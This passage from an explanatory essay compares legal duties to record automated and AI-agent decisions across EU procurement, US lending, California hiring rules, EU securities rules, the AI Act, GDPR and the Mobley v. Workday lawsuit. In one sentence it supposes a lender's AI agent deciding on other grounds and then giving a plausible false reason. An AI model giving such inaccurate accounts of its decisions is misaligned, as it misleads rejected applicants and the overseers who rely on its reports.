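These duties protect only firms that took part, so they would not help the valve maker with the old category code, which never became a candidate. Public procurement mostly deals with this problem by requiring the buyer to publish a notice, so that any supplier can apply, including one that a registry search would miss. If the ministry skipped the notice and had an agent pick whom to invite, it would have to justify that procedure in its report, but it would not have to list the suppliers that the agent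 never found.

The directive applies only above certain contract values. For 2026 and 2027, the threshold for supplies is 140,000 euros for central government and 216,000 for cities and most other public bodies, excluding VAT. An order worth 186,000 euros falls under Article 84 if a ministry places it but not if a city does, though national rules may still apply to the city. Public utilities have a higher threshold and a looser record-keeping duty. *Article 100 Individual reports on procedures for the award of contracts*, from the separate directive for utilities, requires them to keep enough information to justify their decisions later. The wording of Article 84 dates from 2014, according to Better Regulation's *Article 84 Individual reports on procedures for the award of contracts* (2014). The European Commission has announced a revision of procurement law, which the European Parliament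 and the member states would have to adopt before it took effect.

Public procurement is also the only regime in the table with a fixed period in which a choice can be undone. The EU's procurement remedies directive requires the buyer to tell the losing firms its decision and the main reasons, then wait at least ten days before signing. If the ministry had sent its decision on 12 March, it could have signed on 23 March at the earliest. The manufacturer's agent waited ten minutes, and during that time only the purchasing manager knew of its choice.

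American lenders have a similar duty to people they turn down. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal, and must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender would violate this rule if its agent decided on other grounds and then gave a plausible reason such as "limited credit history".

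A lender must generally keep the application, the information it used and the reasons it gave for its decision for 25 months, or 12 months for many business loans. If it sends credit offers to a preselected group, it must also keep the criteria it used to choose that group. A reviewer can check whether the criteria were lawful, but no one has to keep a list of the people those criteria excluded.

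Federal rules require US employers to keep job applications and other hiring records for one year. California's rules on automated decision systems in employment, in force since 1 October 2025, raise this to four years and extend the duty to any data that such a system used or produced, including scores, rankings and shortlists. The duty is only to keep existing data, so if a screening agent returns 15 names and no reasons, the employer complies by keeping the names and the applications.

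Separate Californian privacy rules go further from 1 January 2027. Larger businesses that use technology instead of human judgement to make decisions on jobs or credit must, on request, tell people how the system's logic worked and what decision it produced about them. To do this, they will need a record for each person, so this duty is more useful to a rejected applicant than the requirement to store records for four years.

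### Identifying the algorithm behind a trade

Unlike the other regimes, European securities rules cover who or what made the decision. When an investment firm reports a trade to its regulator, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 requires it to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell, and separately the one responsible for carrying out the trade. The firm must also identify anyone who decided on a client's behalf under a power of representation. Firms must keep data on their orders and trades for five years.

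The firm must give each algorithm a designation, use it consistently and never give it to another. If a person and an algorithm both take part in carrying out a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible by criteria it has set in advance. A purchasing department could adopt the same rule. If the manager approves supplier D within seconds of the agent's order, the criteria would determine which of them to record as responsible, without anyone comparing timestamps.

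These rules were written when an algorithm was a stable piece of code. Each "set of code or trading strategy" must have a unique designation, but it is unclear whether a new prompt or an updated language model requires a new one. The reports also omit trades that a firm considered and rejected.

### Why private purchasing has few such duties

Rejected parties have these rights because of what they stand to lose or whose money is being spent. Public buyers spend taxpayers' money and must treat suppliers equally. Credit and jobs matter greatly to the people who apply for them, and legislatures have prohibited certain grounds for refusing either. Neither reason applies when a manufacturer buys valves, because it spends its own money and a supplier that loses one order can sell to somebody else.

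The German Commercial Code requires the manufacturer to keep business letters for six years and accounting vouchers for eight, so supplier D's confirmation and invoice will survive. Bookkeeping rules exist to let tax authorities and creditors check what a firm did with its money, so they generally do not cover offers that lead to no deal. The law therefore preserves nothing about the 239 suppliers that lost the order.

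There are exceptions. Competition law restricts how a dominant buyer may treat its suppliers, and a framework contract could give K a right to be invited. If an online marketplace takes down K's listing for breaking the site's terms, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the marketplace to give K a statement of reasons, including the facts, the term it relied on and any use of automated means in the decision. K could therefore learn more about why its listing was removed than about why the manufacturer's agent dropped it.

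### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies its record-keeping duties only to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists the sensitive uses, which include employment, credit scoring, insurance pricing, education and law enforcement, but not ordinary supplier selection. If the manufacturer used the same four agents to screen job applicants, they would normally count as a high-risk system.

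The European Commission's online text of the AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must log when someone used them, which reference database they searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the results.

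That list resembles part of a decision record, but it would cover the wrong cases for job applicants. Face recognition gets people into trouble when it matches them, so it makes sense to log matches. In hiring, the people harmed are those the system did not match to a job, and Article 12 does not expressly require logs to name them.

Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Recent American and internet drafts on documentation, evaluation and agents' permissions cover what a system should record or make possible, but they do not specify this either. An employer could satisfy a regulator that its agents produce logs and still be unable to tell an applicant which rule excluded them.

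Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people supervising a system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. This helps ensure that somebody can step in, but the article does not require a record of each opportunity to do so.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives firms more time to comply with Article 12 than the original Act did, but leaves the article's substance unchanged. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

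Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. Two draft standards cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how AI systems should log events, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and relates it to the Act. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the international standard had reached final draft and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment.

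*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The draft called for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It mainly listed error codes, retries, recovery steps, timestamps and identifiers, with no fixed format. An exclusion that works as designed produces no error, so a firm could follow such a list closely and still have little to show a rejected applicant.

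The first AI Act standard that the Commission recognised covers quality management, not logging, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Outsiders have had difficulty following the drafting of the standards, and in November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

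The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Financial Conduct Authority published a paper on good practice in October 2026, but binding duties for financial firms come from the authority's rulebook. Under the rulebook, firms must already keep records good enough for the authority to monitor their compliance, and state which senior manager is responsible for which area. A bank can therefore name a person answerable for its agents even if it can't explain what the agents did.

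### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards whom an AI system screened. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its hiring tools were more likely to reject applicants who were Black, disabled or over forty. On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people join by signing up. Workday speculated that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people, but Lin held that the alleged scale was no reason to withhold notice of the case from them.

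The group includes only people whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Rejected applicants usually can't tell whether they qualify, because employers choose which features to switch on. The court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) therefore set up a three-stage process.

1. Applicants list every employer to which they applied through Workday since 24 September 2020.
2. An outside administrator compares their answers with Workday's list of employers that used the AI features, and invites those with a match to join.
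3. Both sides obtain records from the employers to establish whether the software recommended each person who joined.

The applicants had to type in the employers' names from memory because a menu of names would have revealed Workday's customer list, according to a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) issued two days earlier. The court provided some protection against a faulty list. Workday's version is not "controlling", so the judge can decide disputes about it, and Workday pays for a second check if the list proves incomplete. But the plaintiffs will eventually have to prove that the software did not recommend the members of their group.

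Other companies hold most of the evidence for that. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, some subpoenaed employers had replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday.

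More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to dissolve the group, arguing that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday also argued that the applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also says the employers made the decisions. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

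Missing evidence does not prove that nobody kept records. In January 2026 the court criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had still not subpoenaed any employer (*Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026). Still, much of the effort in this case has gone into establishing who was considered. A dated entry for each application, recording which features were on and what they returned, would have answered that question for each person.

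### Keeping records of rejected people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so it places few limits on what the manufacturer may store about K. It is far more restrictive when agents screen job applicants. An employer may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it, and a rejected applicant can often demand deletion.

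The retention periods for the same kind of record therefore vary widely.

| Record of a rejected applicant | Period |
|---|---|
| Germany, time to claim discrimination and then sue, for a rejection in March 2026 | 2 + 3 = 5 months |
| EU AI Act, logs of a high-risk system | At least 6 months |
| US federal rules, hiring records | 1 year |
| California, including automated decision data | 4 years |

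An employer that uses the same agents in Munich and San Francisco may have to delete one applicant's file years before another's. The AI Act doesn't override this, because Article 19 sets the six-month minimum for providers "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The GDPR's right to deletion only partly conflicts with keeping records, because it has exceptions for data that a firm needs to comply with a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims. An employer can justify keeping an applicant's exclusion entry until the time for a claim has passed. Keeping every application forever in case someone asks is much harder to justify. The sensible course is to delete bulky material, such as full CVs and prompts, early and keep the short entry with the rule, its version and the value used. That entry is still personal data, even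 if a code number replaces the applicant's name, so it needs its own deletion date.

Data-protection law can also require firms to explain automated decisions, which they can do only if they have good records. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

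To give that explanation, a firm must know which version of its procedure it used. For an agent built on a language model, it may also need to run counterfactual tests before the provider withdraws the model. If the firm claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the court requires it to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. That authority or court is the neutral reader K needs in a dispute over several firms' records.

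This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It can still apply when a manager clicks to approve the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agent's shortlist could likewise count as a decision if the recruiter considers only the candidates on it. These rules may change. EU governments agreed their position on simplifying data-protection law in late 2026, but the changes are not yet law.

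Testing for bias creates a sharper conflict, because a firm can't find out whether an agent rejects applicants of one ethnic origin more often without knowing the applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows such tests where they are strictly necessary (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). The firm must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and no other party may have access to the data. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the test, and the firm would have to show what it did through its method, its totals and its written reasons for needing the data.

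### Do detailed records invite lawsuits?

A company lawyer might advise the manufacturer to record less, arguing that an opponent can request and quote every entry, and that writing "excluded: limited delivery record" for 45 suppliers gives each of them something to dispute.

Mobley gives this argument some support. In the May 2026 ruling, the magistrate judge also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm Duane Morris advises employers, conclude that companies should organise such tests under their lawyers' direction. Contracts can also help. CDF Labor Law (2026) points out that Workday's agreement gives each customer ownership of its content, which is why the court found that Workday did not control the data. Favro, in *AI Governance*, recommends drafting data-sharing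 agreements carefully for the same purpose. Workday's main argument against its 15,000 opponents is now that evidence is missing.

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party destroyed them to keep them from its opponent, the court may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. But the rule does not penalise a firm for never making a record, so a firm that logs nothing is safer under it than one that logs everything and then deletes the logs.

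These are reasons a firm might prefer not to know, but they aren't evidence of how many firms act on them. Mobley is one case, and the ruling on bias tests came from a magistrate judge at an early stage. It also favoured the plaintiffs on one point, ordering Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, which it recruits with the same tools.

The privilege that protected the tests covers confidential communication with lawyers for legal advice. It doesn't cover ordinary facts, so a firm can't hide a rejected applicant's score by sending a copy to its legal department. It also doesn't cover records that an agent writes in the normal course of business. A firm can therefore record what happened in one file and have its lawyers assess it in another, without giving up the privilege for the assessment.

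In some places, an employer's failure to test for bias or explain its decisions can count against it in a discrimination case. California's employment rules treat a lack of bias testing as relevant evidence, along with the quality and results of any tests the employer did carry out. In Germany, an applicant who can show facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which then needs records of its reasons to meet it. The EU Court of Justice held in Meister (2012) that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can be one of those facts.

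Whether keeping fewer records protects a firm thus depends largely on who has to prove what. Keeping fewer can help Workday, because its opponents must show that the software screened them, but it would hurt a German employer facing a plausible claim, a ministry that has to justify an award, or an American lender that must give an applicant its specific reasons.

The manufacturer has less to fear than its lawyer suggests, because K probably has no right to be considered and so has little to sue over. The manufacturer may well need the record for its own claims, for example if supplier D disputes the terms of the order or the head of purchasing denies authorising it. Once K threatens legal action, the manufacturer should suspend any automatic deletion of the March files.
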